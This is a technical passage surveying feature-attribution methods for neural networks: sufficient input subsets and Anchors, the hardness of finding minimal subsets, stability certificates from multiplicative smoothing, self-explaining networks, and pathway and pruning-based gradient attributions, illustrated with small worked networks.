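In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) search for such rules, which they call anchors. Their method works with any model and allows the rules some exceptions. A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that receive the prediction it explains, and the user sets the minimum precision. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that precision is the same as their sufficiency measure. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, from anchors than from linear explanations or no explanation.

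A higher minimum precision usually makes a rule apply to fewer inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues used a minimum of 0.5 to obtain the rule for the 38-year-old farm worker in the Adult data. They also tried a minimum of 0.95.

| | Minimum 0.5 | Minimum 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| People the rule covers | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of these, predicted low income | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Estimated sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.98 |
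| People who received this rule as their explanation | 2,364 | 53 |

The stricter rule's exception rate is less than half as high, but the rule covers 77 percent fewer people. Only 53 people received it as their explanation, so many fewer explanations match exactly. One of its conditions uses the survey weight, which estimates how many people in the population the record represents. The model may use this number, or the search may have found a condition that happened to remove some exceptions. Either way, the survey weight is an odd reason to give the farm worker for his prediction.

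The Alan Turing Institute lists further practical limits. Anchors has to divide continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. It needs many samples to check a rule's precision, and it may find no rule if the required precision is too high.

### Three definitions and their cost

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three kinds of sufficiency according to what happens to the features outside $S$.

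- Baseline sufficiency: the prediction stays the same when these features take fixed baseline values.
- Probabilistic sufficiency: it stays the same with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when they take random values from a chosen distribution, given the values in $S$.
- Robust sufficiency: it stays the same for every setting of these features within a distance $\epsilon$ of their original values.

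If $\epsilon$ is large enough to include all permitted inputs, robust sufficiency is the same as exact sufficiency, and inheritance holds in full. With a smaller $\epsilon$, inheritance can fail because the permitted changes are centred on the original input. For instance, at $(0.6, 0.6)$ with $\epsilon = 0.25$, $x_1$ alone is sufficient for a "yes" because $x_2$ can't fall below 0.35. At $(0.6, 0.35)$, $x_1$ and the decision are the same, but $x_2$ can now fall to 0.1, which changes the decision to "no".

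With probabilistic sufficiency, at least a share $1 - \delta$ of the inputs with the same values in $S$ receive the same prediction, and $S$ is also sufficient for each of those inputs. Baseline sufficiency gives no such guarantee. The word "great" with every other word blanked out may get a positive prediction, but this doesn't determine the prediction for "not great".

Finding the smallest subset is hard under every definition. When the other features are set to a baseline, one run of a ReLU network can check a proposed subset, but $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. Bassan and colleagues prove that this search is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. For robust sufficiency, even checking one subset is hard, because the check has to rule out every setting of the other features that would change the prediction. The search is then complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class most computer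 scientists believe is harder than NP. The probabilistic version is hard for another such class, $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$.

Approximation doesn't help much in the worst case. Returning the whole input gives a subset at most $n$ times as large as the smallest non-empty one. Bassan and colleagues prove that for baseline and probabilistic sufficiency, guaranteeing a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ is NP-hard for any $\varepsilon > 0$, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much better than returning the whole input. For robust sufficiency, they prove hardness for factors up to $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$. These theorems explain why practical methods give up the guarantee of a smallest subset, though they don't show how long a heuristic takes on a typical network.

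### Several subsets for one input

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) replaces the full search with step-by-step elimination. The user sets a threshold $\tau$ for the output, and the method fills in each missing feature with a mask, normally the feature's average value.

1. Starting from the full input, mask the feature whose loss leaves the output highest. Repeat until every feature is masked.
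2. Restore the features in reverse order until the output reaches $\tau$. The restored features form one sufficient input subset.
3. Mask this subset permanently and look for another among the remaining features. Stop when those can no longer reach $\tau$.

Removing any single feature from one of these subsets makes the output fall below $\tau$, although a smaller sufficient subset may exist. Finding each subset takes on the order of $p^2$ runs of the model, where $p$ is the number of features.

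With a mask of zeros and $\tau = 0.9$, this procedure returns two subsets at $(0.95, 0.95)$, each containing one feature. At $(0.85, 0.5)$ it returns a single subset containing both. It can therefore distinguish OR from AND, while equal scores of 1/2 can't. Carter and colleagues prove this more generally for separate groups of features, where each group can reach $\tau$ only as a whole. The procedure returns every group if the function is a maximum over the groups, and one subset that combines them all if it is a minimum.

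Returning several subsets only partly solves the problem of choosing between them, because they can't overlap. Suppose any two of three features are enough. The procedure returns one of the three sufficient pairs and stops, since the remaining feature can't reach the threshold alone. Two similar inputs could receive different pairs. The choice of mask also matters. If the two inputs of the three-unit network average 0.5 each, replacing both with their averages still gives an output of 1, so the procedure finds nothing to explain.

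In tests on beer reviews, the procedure found three separate groups of words in one review, each sufficient for a positive prediction about aroma. When Carter and colleagues instead chose the same number of words by their scores from integrated gradients or LIME, the output often fell far below the threshold. High-scoring words are therefore not always sufficient. Conti and colleagues use the term "sufficiency constraint" for a different requirement, which is to keep the smallest set of top features that carries a chosen share of the total score. At $(0.85, 0.5)$, $x_1$ has 63 percent of the score from integrated gradients, so a cut-off of 60 percent would keep only $x_1$, even though $x_1$ alone doesn't guarantee a "yes".

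Some evidence suggests that similar subsets recur across inputs. Carter and colleagues grouped the subsets from many images of the digit 4 and found eight recurring patterns, including a pair of parallel slanted lines. Among the beer reviews, one group consisted of fruit words such as "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple". But a grouping algorithm puts similar subsets together, so these results don't show how often two similar inputs receive the same subset. Subsets from one network also usually weren't enough to produce the same decision in another network trained for the same task.

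Some of the subsets make no sense to people. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) applies the same procedure to image classifiers and finds that they make confident predictions from regions with no meaningful features. Bassan and colleagues later found that the procedure kept 0.15 percent of an ImageNet picture on average, or about 75 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Averaging several models, or hiding random parts of the input during training, made the subsets more meaningful but didn't remove the problem.

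### Adding features back

Under the exact definition, adding features to a sufficient subset never makes it insufficient, but it can when the features outside the subset are replaced with a baseline. For example, in "The film was not great, it was superb", the word "great" alone may be enough for a positive prediction. Restoring "not" could make the prediction negative, and then restoring "superb" could make it positive again.

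Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give an example with a photograph of a goldfish. The quarter of the image with the highest SHAP scores was enough for the class "goldfish", but adding one more patch changed the class to "axolotl". They represent an explanation as a mask $\varphi(x)$ of ones and zeros, and write $x \odot \alpha$ for the input with every feature outside mask $\alpha$ set to zero. The explanation is stable if

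$$f(x \odot \alpha) \text{ and } f(x \odot \varphi(x)) \text{ have the same class for every } \alpha \text{ that contains } \varphi(x).$$

This property concerns one explanation under different masks, unlike stability between nearby inputs. If the explanation keeps $k$ of $n$ features, there are $2^{n-k}$ masks to check. Xue and colleagues therefore consider two weaker properties. Incremental stability with radius $r$ covers adding up to $r$ features to the explanation, and decremental stability covers removing up to $r$ unselected features from the full input.

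To guarantee these properties, they replace a classifier $h$ with its average prediction over randomly masked copies of the input,

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[h(x \odot s)\big],$$

where each feature survives with probability $\lambda$. They call this multiplicative smoothing. Suppose two explanation masks differ in $m$ features. After random masking, the two copies of the input can differ only if at least one of those features survives, which happens with probability at most $\lambda m$. Each class probability lies between 0 and 1, so its average changes by at most $\lambda m$. In the worst case, the leading class loses this much and the runner-up gains it. The class therefore can't change while fewer than

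$$r = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda}$$

features are added, where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes for the masked input. The same formula with the probabilities for the full input gives the decremental radius. With $\lambda = 1/8$ and a gap of 0.6, the radius is 2.4, so adding any two features leaves the class unchanged.

The proof works for any classifier and doesn't require the masks to keep each feature independently of the others. Xue and colleagues can therefore generate the masks from a single random number, so 64 runs of the model give the exact average.

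But the gap is at most 1, so the radius is at most $1/(2\lambda)$, which is 4 when $\lambda = 1/8$. In the image experiments, each picture had 64 patches and a typical explanation kept 16. To cover every possible addition, the two radii would each have to reach 24, which requires $\lambda$ to be at most 1/48. The classifier would then receive only about one patch at a time.

Smaller values of $\lambda$ also reduce accuracy. Xue and colleagues saw the sharpest loss in ResNet50, a convolutional network, and smaller losses in two transformers. On the three-unit network, smoothing with $\lambda = 1/2$ lowers the output from 1 to 0.5 at $(1, 0)$ and to 0.75 at $(1, 1)$, so neither input still gets a "yes". The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not to the original. It is also conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that changed the class, they often found none within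 half of the input.

### How often an addition changes the prediction

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, measure how often additions leave the prediction unchanged. For a random mask that adds up to $r$ features, the stability rate $\tau_r$ is the probability that the prediction survives. They estimate it by sampling such masks and running the original model, so they don't need smoothing. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability $1 - \delta$, the sample needs

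$$N \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

masks. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ this is 738, however many features there are.

They also give a certificate for the stricter property that no addition changes the prediction. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, it requires that 59 random masks all leave the prediction unchanged. But this shows only that additions that change the prediction are probably rare. In their experiments, the explanation kept 49 of an image's 196 patches. If exactly one of the other 147 patches changed the prediction when added by itself, a test with 59 masks of radius 1 would miss it about two times in three. The smoothing theorem gives a smaller radius but allows no exceptions within it.

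On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all did better than random patches. On short texts the methods were harder to tell apart. The plotted radii go up to 100 patches, but the largest are less demanding than they look, because a random mask with radius 100 typically adds only about 74 patches. This is because there are far more ways to choose about half of 147 patches than to choose 100.

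Jin and colleagues find that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, generally raises the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. This is partly because smoothing multiplies each term $d(T)$, the share of the output assigned to the set of features $T$, by $\lambda^{|T|}$, so it shrinks interactions more than the contributions of single features. For OR at $(1, 1)$ with $\lambda = 1/2$, the two single-feature terms fall from 1 to $1/2$, while the interaction term goes from $-1$ to $-1/4$.

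They use this to prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate from $1 - Q/\gamma$ to $1 - \lambda Q/\gamma$, where $Q$ depends on the terms and $\gamma$ is the distance to the decision boundary. The comparison keeps $\gamma$ fixed, but smoothing can also shrink it. For a model that only adds up contributions and has its boundary at zero, smoothing multiplies both the changes and the distance by $\lambda$, so the stability rate stays the same. The experiments are therefore better evidence for mild smoothing than the theorem is.

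All these guarantees cover only partly masked copies of one input, in which each feature has either its original value or the baseline value. They don't cover another photograph that has the same 49 patches but differs elsewhere. They are stronger than baseline sufficiency but weaker than exact sufficiency, which does cover such photographs.

### Filling in the missing features

Sufficiency tests that replace features may create inputs unlike anything in the training data, the same problem that led Sundararajan and colleagues to abandon pixel-altering tests. Bassan and colleagues argue that searching for the smallest subset can make this problem worse, because the search tests many such inputs.

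In their results on handwritten digits, how often a subset preserves the prediction depends heavily on how the other pixels are filled. The table gives the percentage of subsets from three existing methods that preserved the prediction under small adversarial changes to the other pixels, and when those pixels were all zero. "Gradient search" is their name for a method that uses gradients to find the subset.

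| Method | Average size, % of pixels | Preserved under small changes, % | Preserved with zeros, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0 | 97.5 | 16.1 |
| Sufficient input subsets | 2.4 | 98.1 | 46.1 |
| Gradient search | 40.4 | 97.6 | 16.7 |

So the same subset can look almost perfectly sufficient or mostly insufficient. The high percentages are also less impressive than they appear, because even an empty subset is sufficient under small changes if no small change to the whole image can alter the prediction.

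Carter and colleagues defend masking with average values by comparing it with masking with random values from the data. The two changed the predictions by roughly the same amount, while zeros had a larger effect. This supports their choice of mask but doesn't answer the objection, because they drew each random value from that feature's own distribution, independently of the other features, so the combined input can be just as unrealistic.

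Another defence is that the prediction on a blanked-out image is still a fact about the model. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* argues that such behaviour may matter when a system meets unfamiliar situations. If a cancer detector makes a confident prediction from only the ruler in a medical image, its developers should know. However, such a prediction would not show that the detector relied on the ruler in the complete image.

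Unrealistic inputs can also make subsets too large. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in real data. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the decision is "yes", and every real input with $x_1 = 0.5$ gets the same decision. The exact definition still requires both features, because it also covers the input $(0.5, 0)$, which never occurs.

We can avoid invented inputs altogether by counting real ones, as Dasgupta and colleagues did when they checked the predictions for 7,438 people who satisfied a rule. This works if enough real inputs share the explanation. If the explanation is 75 exact pixel values in a photograph, usually no other real photograph will share them.

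### Networks trained to name their own subset

If masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model, one remedy is to include them in its training. Researchers had already done this with random masks, but Bassan and colleagues object that random masking may hide features the model needs. Their networks learn which features to keep. Each network has one output for the prediction and another that gives every feature a number between 0 and 1. The features with numbers of at least 0.5 form the subset $S$. The network then runs again with the other features masked, and training minimises

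$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises masked inputs that change the original prediction, and the third, weighted by $\xi$, penalises large subsets. The masks can use a baseline, random values or adversarial changes, depending on which kind of sufficiency the user wants.

The next table compares such networks with the existing methods applied to ordinary networks. Each cell gives, in percent, the average subset size and the share of subsets that preserved the prediction under adversarial changes of at most 0.12 per pixel value.

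| Method | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0 / 97.5 | 20.9 / 86.5 | 20.3 / 88.9 |
| Sufficient input subsets | 2.4 / 98.1 | 0.9 / 84.6 | 0.15 / 77.3 |
| Gradient search | 40.4 / 97.6 | 60.7 / 92.4 | 79.0 / 90.9 |
| Self-explaining network | 1.4 / 99.3 | 13.0 / 90.4 | 0.46 / 80.9 |

The self-explaining networks gave their subsets almost instantly, while the other methods took two to four and a half minutes per ImageNet picture. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on the digits but fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

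The comparison favours the new networks because their training resembles adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes anywhere in the input. For such a network, a tiny or even empty subset is enough to pass this test. Some of the improvement may come from a more robust model rather than from a better choice of features.

The subsets were much larger on text. With random replacement words, they contained 50 percent of a film review and 54 percent of the input in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They preserved the prediction about 95 percent of the time in both tasks. Bassan and colleagues note that in an experiment on digits, the size settled at 50 percent when the penalty on size was close to zero, because the selection hardly changed from its random starting point. The same effect may partly explain the text results, in which case many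 of the selected words would be arbitrary.

Training the selection and the prediction together also allows the network to develop a code like the one in Weinbauer and colleagues' example, which uses a comma and a full stop. The network could keep only one of these marks, depending on its prediction, and learn to classify the masked reviews by that mark. Every subset would then pass the test with blanked-out words, although the punctuation had no effect on the prediction for the complete review. Checking complete reviews would expose the code, because negative reviews contain commas too.

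## Why trace an attribution through only some of a network's units?

A sufficient subset leaves out input features, but an explainer can instead keep every feature and leave out some of the network's internal units. In the three-unit network, the gradient jumps between $(0.49, 0.50)$ and $(0.51, 0.50)$ because $h_3$ switches on. At the second input $h_3$ is only 0.01, while $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0.51 and 0.50. If we keep only $h_1$ and $h_2$, the two strongest units, the gradient is $(1, 1)$ at both inputs. Dropping $h_3$ changes the output at the second input from 1.00 to 1.01 and leaves the output at the first unchanged.

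The units that an explanation keeps form its unit subset, which researchers who study image networks call a pathway. The case for using one rests on three claims:

- Fewer units mean fewer borders between linear regions, so more inputs share one gradient.
- Units that contribute little to the output can still make the gradient vary a lot.
- If two inputs have the same subset, we can check a definite sense in which the network processed them alike.

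### Fewer borders between regions

The claim about borders is exact for a network with one hidden layer, whose output is

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^\top x + b_j).$$

Unit $j$ switches on or off at the border where $w_j^\top x + b_j = 0$. No other unit appears in this equation, so dropping some units doesn't move the borders of the others. Two inputs in the same linear region stay in the same region, and the regions on either side of a dropped border merge. If the inputs are two-dimensional, the borders of $n$ units are straight lines, which divide the plane into at most $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ regions, or 56 for ten units and 16 for five.

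However, this argument depends on using the same subset for both inputs. A method that selects units separately for each input can create new borders. Suppose we keep only the strongest unit of the three-unit network. At $(0.31, 0.30)$ this is $h_1$, and the gradient through it is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.30, 0.31)$ it is $h_2$, and the gradient is $(0, 1)$. The full gradient is $(1, 1)$ at both inputs, so in this case the selection causes the disagreement.

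Choosing units by a threshold may only move the point where the gradient jumps. If we keep every unit that contributes at least 0.05 to the output, $h_3$ joins the subset once the inputs sum to 1.05, so the gradient drops to $(0, 0)$ there instead of at 1. Always keeping the two largest units avoids the jump, because $h_3$ never exceeds $h_1$ or $h_2$ on the permitted inputs. But the explanation is then $(1, 1)$ everywhere, as for the model $x_1 + x_2$. At $(0.9, 0.9)$ the two units give an output of 1.8, while the network's output is 1.

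In deeper networks, dropping a unit can even add borders, because later units depend on earlier ones. Suppose we add a second layer to the three-unit network, with units that switch on when $f$ exceeds 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. Since $f$ never exceeds 1, the new units stay off and the network still has two linear regions. If we set $h_3$ to zero and keep the new units, $f$ becomes $x_1 + x_2$, which can reach 2. The border at 1 disappears, but new ones appear at 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, which makes four regions.

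### Why weak units change the gradient so much

A unit's contribution to the output is roughly its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. When a ReLU unit has just switched on, its activation is close to zero, so its contribution is too. But its derivative with respect to the inputs has already jumped from zero to its full value, so the gradient of the output jumps too.

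We can measure this effect by dividing each feature's score among the units. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, use a two-step attribution. The first step attributes the output to the units of one layer, and the second attributes each unit's score to the input features. For gradient times input on a piecewise-linear network, the chain rule gives

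$$x_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_k x_p\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k}\, \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_p}.$$

The left side is the ordinary score of feature $p$, and each term on the right is the share of that score that passes through unit $k$, so the shares sum exactly to the score. The table lists the shares for the three-unit network at $(0.51, 0.50)$.

| Unit | Contribution to the output | Share of $x_1$'s score | Share of $x_2$'s score |
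|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $h_3$ | $-0.01$ | $-0.51$ | $-0.50$ |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The third unit changes the output by only 0.01, yet it cancels both features' scores completely. Its shares sum to $-1.01$ instead of $-0.01$, and the difference comes from its bias of $-1$, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradients.

The table also shows that the subset $\{h_1, h_2\}$ leaves out an attribution about as large as the one it keeps. Whether leaving it out is an improvement depends on which change to the input we want to predict. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 1.00 to 0.50, a drop close to the score of 0.51 through the two units, whereas the full score is zero. But if $x_1$ rises, the output stays at 1, and only the full gradient predicts this correctly.

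For integrated gradients and Shapley values, Chormai and colleagues' practical versions don't preserve these sums for each feature. Take a network with units $a = x_1$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 - 1)$ and output $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. At $(1, 1)$, integrated gradients computed directly on the inputs are $1/3$ and $2/3$. The two-step version gives each unit $1/2$, then passes these scores back to the features, which also get $1/2$ each. The scores differ, though their total is the same, because the second step treats each unit's score as a fixed multiple of its activation. A nested calculation without that shortcut would restore the sums, but it takes a lot of computation.

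### When the omitted unit is strong

The case for using a subset is much weaker at $(1, 1)$, where all three units have an activation of 1. The next table shows what happens when we keep some units and set the others to zero.

| Units kept at $(1, 1)$ | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | $(0, 0)$ |
| $h_1$ | 1 | $(1, 0)$ |
| $h_2$ | 1 | $(0, 1)$ |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 2 | $(1, 1)$ |
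| $h_1$ and $h_3$ | 0 | $(0, -1)$ |

As in the OR case, either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone reproduces the output exactly, but they give different explanations, so matching the output is not enough to determine the explanation. The two units that gave a good answer at $(0.51, 0.50)$ now produce twice the correct output, because this pair excludes the unit that prevents double counting.

### Pruning a network for one input

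Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, developed a method called PruneGrad for doing this with large networks. Pruning normally removes units from a network permanently, to make it smaller and faster. PruneGrad removes them for a single input and then computes the gradient of what is left. With $m$ for a list of ones and zeros that records which units to keep, the aim is

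$$\min_m \big|f(x; m) - f(x)\big| \quad \text{with at most } \kappa \text{ units kept}.$$

There are too many subsets to try, so the method makes two approximations. It treats the effect of removing several units as the sum of their separate effects, and it estimates each separate effect by

$$\left| h_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i} \right|.$$

One backward pass through the network gives all these scores. After removing the lowest-scoring units, a second backward pass gives the attribution.

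At $(1, 1)$ the assumption that effects add up fails badly. Removing any one unit of the three-unit network changes the output by 1, so the estimate for removing both $h_2$ and $h_3$ is 2, but removing both leaves the output unchanged.

On real image networks, Khakzar and colleagues found that they could remove roughly half of the units without changing the output. But in ResNet-8, the smallest of their networks, about half the units are already inactive on an average CIFAR-10 image, and removing an inactive ReLU unit doesn't change the attribution because the unit passes no gradient. Only further pruning can change the attribution, and it can also change the output. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they chose to remove 70 percent of the units, which changed the output by 15 percent on average. Above 80 percent, the pruning removed units that contributed strongly.

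Another of their experiments indirectly supports the claim about borders. They searched in 20 small steps, rather than taking a single gradient, for the change to the image that most increased the pruned network's output. The pixels this search highlighted were about as important as those the single gradient highlighted, as expected if the gradient changed little over that distance. On the unpruned network, the search highlighted unimportant pixels. Just preventing inactive units from switching on during the search clearly improved the results, so units that are off at the input but switch on nearby seem to be part of the problem.

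### Subsets that use inactive units

The pruning objective can also select the wrong units. Take $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(f - 1.2)$, the first of the second-layer units above, and let the larger network's output be $f - \tfrac{4}{3} g$. At $(0.9, 0.9)$, $f = 1$ and $g = 0$, so the output is 1. If we remove $h_3$, $f$ rises to 1.8 and $g$ rises to 0.6, so the output is still $1.8 - 0.8 = 1$. The pruned network gives the right output by using a unit that was inactive in the original computation. Its gradient is $(-1/3, -1/3)$, which wrongly implies that raising either input would lower the output. Removing $g$ instead of $h_3$ would also preserve the output, and both solutions score equally well under the objective.

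In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues built a deliberately bad pruning algorithm to show that this can happen in a real network. It repeatedly removes the unit with the smallest nonzero score but leaves inactive units in place, some of which switch on as other units are removed. They ran it on VGG-16, an image classifier, with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and kept 10 percent of the units. About 69 percent of those had been inactive on the original picture.

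They also tested distillation-guided routing, a published method from Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. It multiplies each unit's activation by an adjustable gate $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x; \lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_i \lambda_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the change in the output and the second term pushes gates towards zero. When every gate started at 1, as in Wang and colleagues' own work, about 8 percent of the selected units had been inactive. When the gates started at random values, the pathways moved further from the original activity.

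The 69 percent figure is evidence that bad solutions exist, but not that ordinary pruning finds them, because the algorithm was built to produce them. The 8 percent figure is more relevant to a method people might use, and it is fairly low. But the effect of the starting values is a serious problem for comparing subsets, because two runs on the same image can select different units.

### Selecting units by contribution

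Khakzar and colleagues therefore select the units with the largest contributions and drop the requirement to match the output. One version estimates contributions the same way as PruneGrad. The other computes integrated gradients for the units of each layer, with a baseline of zero. Both give inactive units a score of zero, so neither can select them if the threshold is above zero.

They also made images that maximised the output of a network restricted to each pathway. For a photograph of figs, with 2 percent of the units kept, the pathways selected by contribution produced recognisable figs. Most of the pathways selected by pruning produced something like noise, although distillation-guided routing did better when its gates started at 1. This suggests that contribution selects relevant units, but the evidence is only a few pictures judged by eye.

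Khakzar and colleagues rank the units of all layers together, because the integrated gradients in each layer sum to the change in the output when that whole layer goes to zero. This puts the scores on the same scale, but a large layer's total is spread over more units, so each may rank lower. VGG-16 has about 3.2 million units in its first layer and only 4,096 in its last hidden layer, so the ranking may favour late layers just because they have fewer units.

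Integrated gradients can also be applied to internal units in several ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that some recent versions scale the activations directly, as if they were inputs, while an older method called conductance scales the real inputs and follows how the activations change. In the network with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, scaling the activations gives each unit a score of $1/2$, but conductance gives $a$ a score of $1/3$ and $b$ a score of $2/3$. A ranking of units therefore depends on the version used.

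### The local-linearity theorem

To compute the attribution, called the pathway gradient, Khakzar and colleagues hold each omitted unit at its original activation instead of setting it to zero, and let no gradient pass through it. This prevents inactive units from switching on. But the simplified network then has the original output at $x$ whichever units one keeps, even if one keeps none, so the output can no longer be used to check the choice of units.

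They prove that this simplified network is locally linear, meaning that its gradient stays constant in some ball around the input. If $z_j$ is the value of unit $j$ before the ReLU, the distance to the unit's nearest border is $|z_j| / \|\nabla z_j\|$, as long as its gradient doesn't change on the way. The largest ball without a border has the radius

$$\min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\|\nabla z_j\|}.$$

Every unit in the pathway is active, so every $z_j$ is above zero and the radius is positive.

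This guarantee is weaker than it appears, because it also holds for an ordinary ReLU network at any input that isn't exactly on a border. Agreement depends on the size of the ball, and the theorem doesn't imply that a pathway's ball is larger than the original network's.

The distance to the nearest border can be much smaller for a pathway than for the full network. For example, suppose we add a unit $k = \mathrm{ReLU}(f - 0.9)$ to the three-unit network. At $(0.9, 0.9)$, the full network's nearest border is that of $h_3$, at a distance of $0.8/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.57$. If the pathway consists of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $k$, with $h_3$ held at 0.8, then $k$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.7)$, whose border is only $0.1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.07$ away. In the full network, $h_3$ rises and falls with the inputs and keeps $f$ at 1, so $k$ is far from switching off. When $h_3$ is fixed, $f$ changes with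 the inputs, and a small decrease in them switches $k$ off.

### Tests on image networks

Khakzar and colleagues tested the pathway gradient in three ways. In the degradation test, they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first and measured how much the output changed. They didn't start with the highest-scoring pixels because Srinivas and Fleuret had found that random scores did about as well as real methods in that order. In the retraining test, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from every image and trained a new network on the altered images. If the new network remains accurate, the removed pixels were not essential. The table gives the area under each test's curve, and lower is better in every column. Birdsnap is a dataset of bird photographs.

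| Method | Degradation, ImageNet | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.044 | 0.702 | 0.243 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, PruneGrad's scores | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, integrated gradients on units | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
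| The same, with a smoothed map | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

Tracing the gradient through selected units clearly improves on the plain gradient and on integrated gradients for pixels. But it only roughly matches Grad-CAM, which doesn't select units for each input and produces much coarser maps. The 2019 results are similar. A version of PruneGrad for an intermediate layer did better than Grad-CAM when evaluated by retraining, but the pixel version did not.

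The retraining score depends partly on how smooth the map is. Smoothing the pathway's map improved the result on CIFAR-10 from 0.574 to 0.524, with the same units selected. A grainy map leaves fragments of an object visible, and a new network can learn from them. Grad-CAM's maps are already smooth because it enlarges a small map.

Khakzar and colleagues suggest that units work better than pixels because each unit responds to a group of related pixels. Removing one pixel of an object rarely matters, but removing a unit can stand for removing the whole group. This explanation is plausible and doesn't involve borders between linear regions. None of the eight methods in their comparison traces the gradient through the same number of randomly chosen active units, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right units and how much from using fewer.

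The randomization test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checks whether the attribution changes. An attribution that stays the same can't be describing what the network learned. Both PruneGrad and the pathway gradient passed on ResNet-50. The plain gradient also passed, despite doing badly on the other two tests, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

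The three tests are evidence that a well-chosen pathway highlights relevant pixels. The claim that it makes explanations agree has much less direct support, because none of the tests compares the explanations of two inputs. Two years after the pathway paper, *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (Khakzar, 2023) still described attribution as an open problem, because methods give substantially different results and the tests meant to evaluate them conflict.

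### Guided backpropagation also drops signals

Other methods leave out part of the gradient and produce worse explanations as a result. Guided backpropagation passes a gradient back through a unit only if the unit is active and the gradient is positive. In the three-unit network, the gradient that reaches $h_3$ is $-1$, so the method blocks it and returns $(1, 1)$ at both $(0.49, 0.50)$ and $(0.51, 0.50)$, the same as the gradient through $h_1$ and $h_2$.

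Guided backpropagation's maps of real images look sharp and convincing, but Khakzar and colleagues found that the maps stayed very similar when random weights replaced the trained ones. Earlier theoretical work, which they cite, had shown that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, including details such as edges. Its maps for two similar images can therefore be similar simply because the images are.

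RectGrad is even closer to a unit subset. It passes a gradient back only if the product of that gradient and the unit's activation exceeds a threshold, so it selects units by contribution. Yet it also failed the randomization test in the 2019 experiments. Unlike PruneGrad, which scores all units with the unaltered gradient before removing any, RectGrad calculates its products from gradients it has already filtered in later layers. It also drops every negative contribution, however large, while PruneGrad ranks contributions by their absolute size. Khakzar and colleagues don't test which difference matters, so other methods that select units by contribution might also fail.

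Losing negative contributions is a problem for unit subsets too. Inhibitory units such as $h_3$ lower the output. In a sentiment model, such a unit might reduce the effect of "great" after "not", and an explanation without it would miss the reason for the prediction. The version of the pathway gradient that uses integrated gradients can drop these units if one applies its published selection rule literally, because the rule keeps the units with the highest signed scores. At $(1, 1)$ the three units score 1, 1 and $-1$, so the rule drops $h_3$ first. Ranking by absolute value avoids this, but in this example all three units tie.

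### Single neurons or directions

All these methods are based on the assumption that single neurons are sensible units to keep or drop. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) question this assumption in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. Some neurons respond to very different kinds of images, and several neurons often fire together to represent one concept, so studying neurons individually can be misleading. Dey and colleagues instead look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer.

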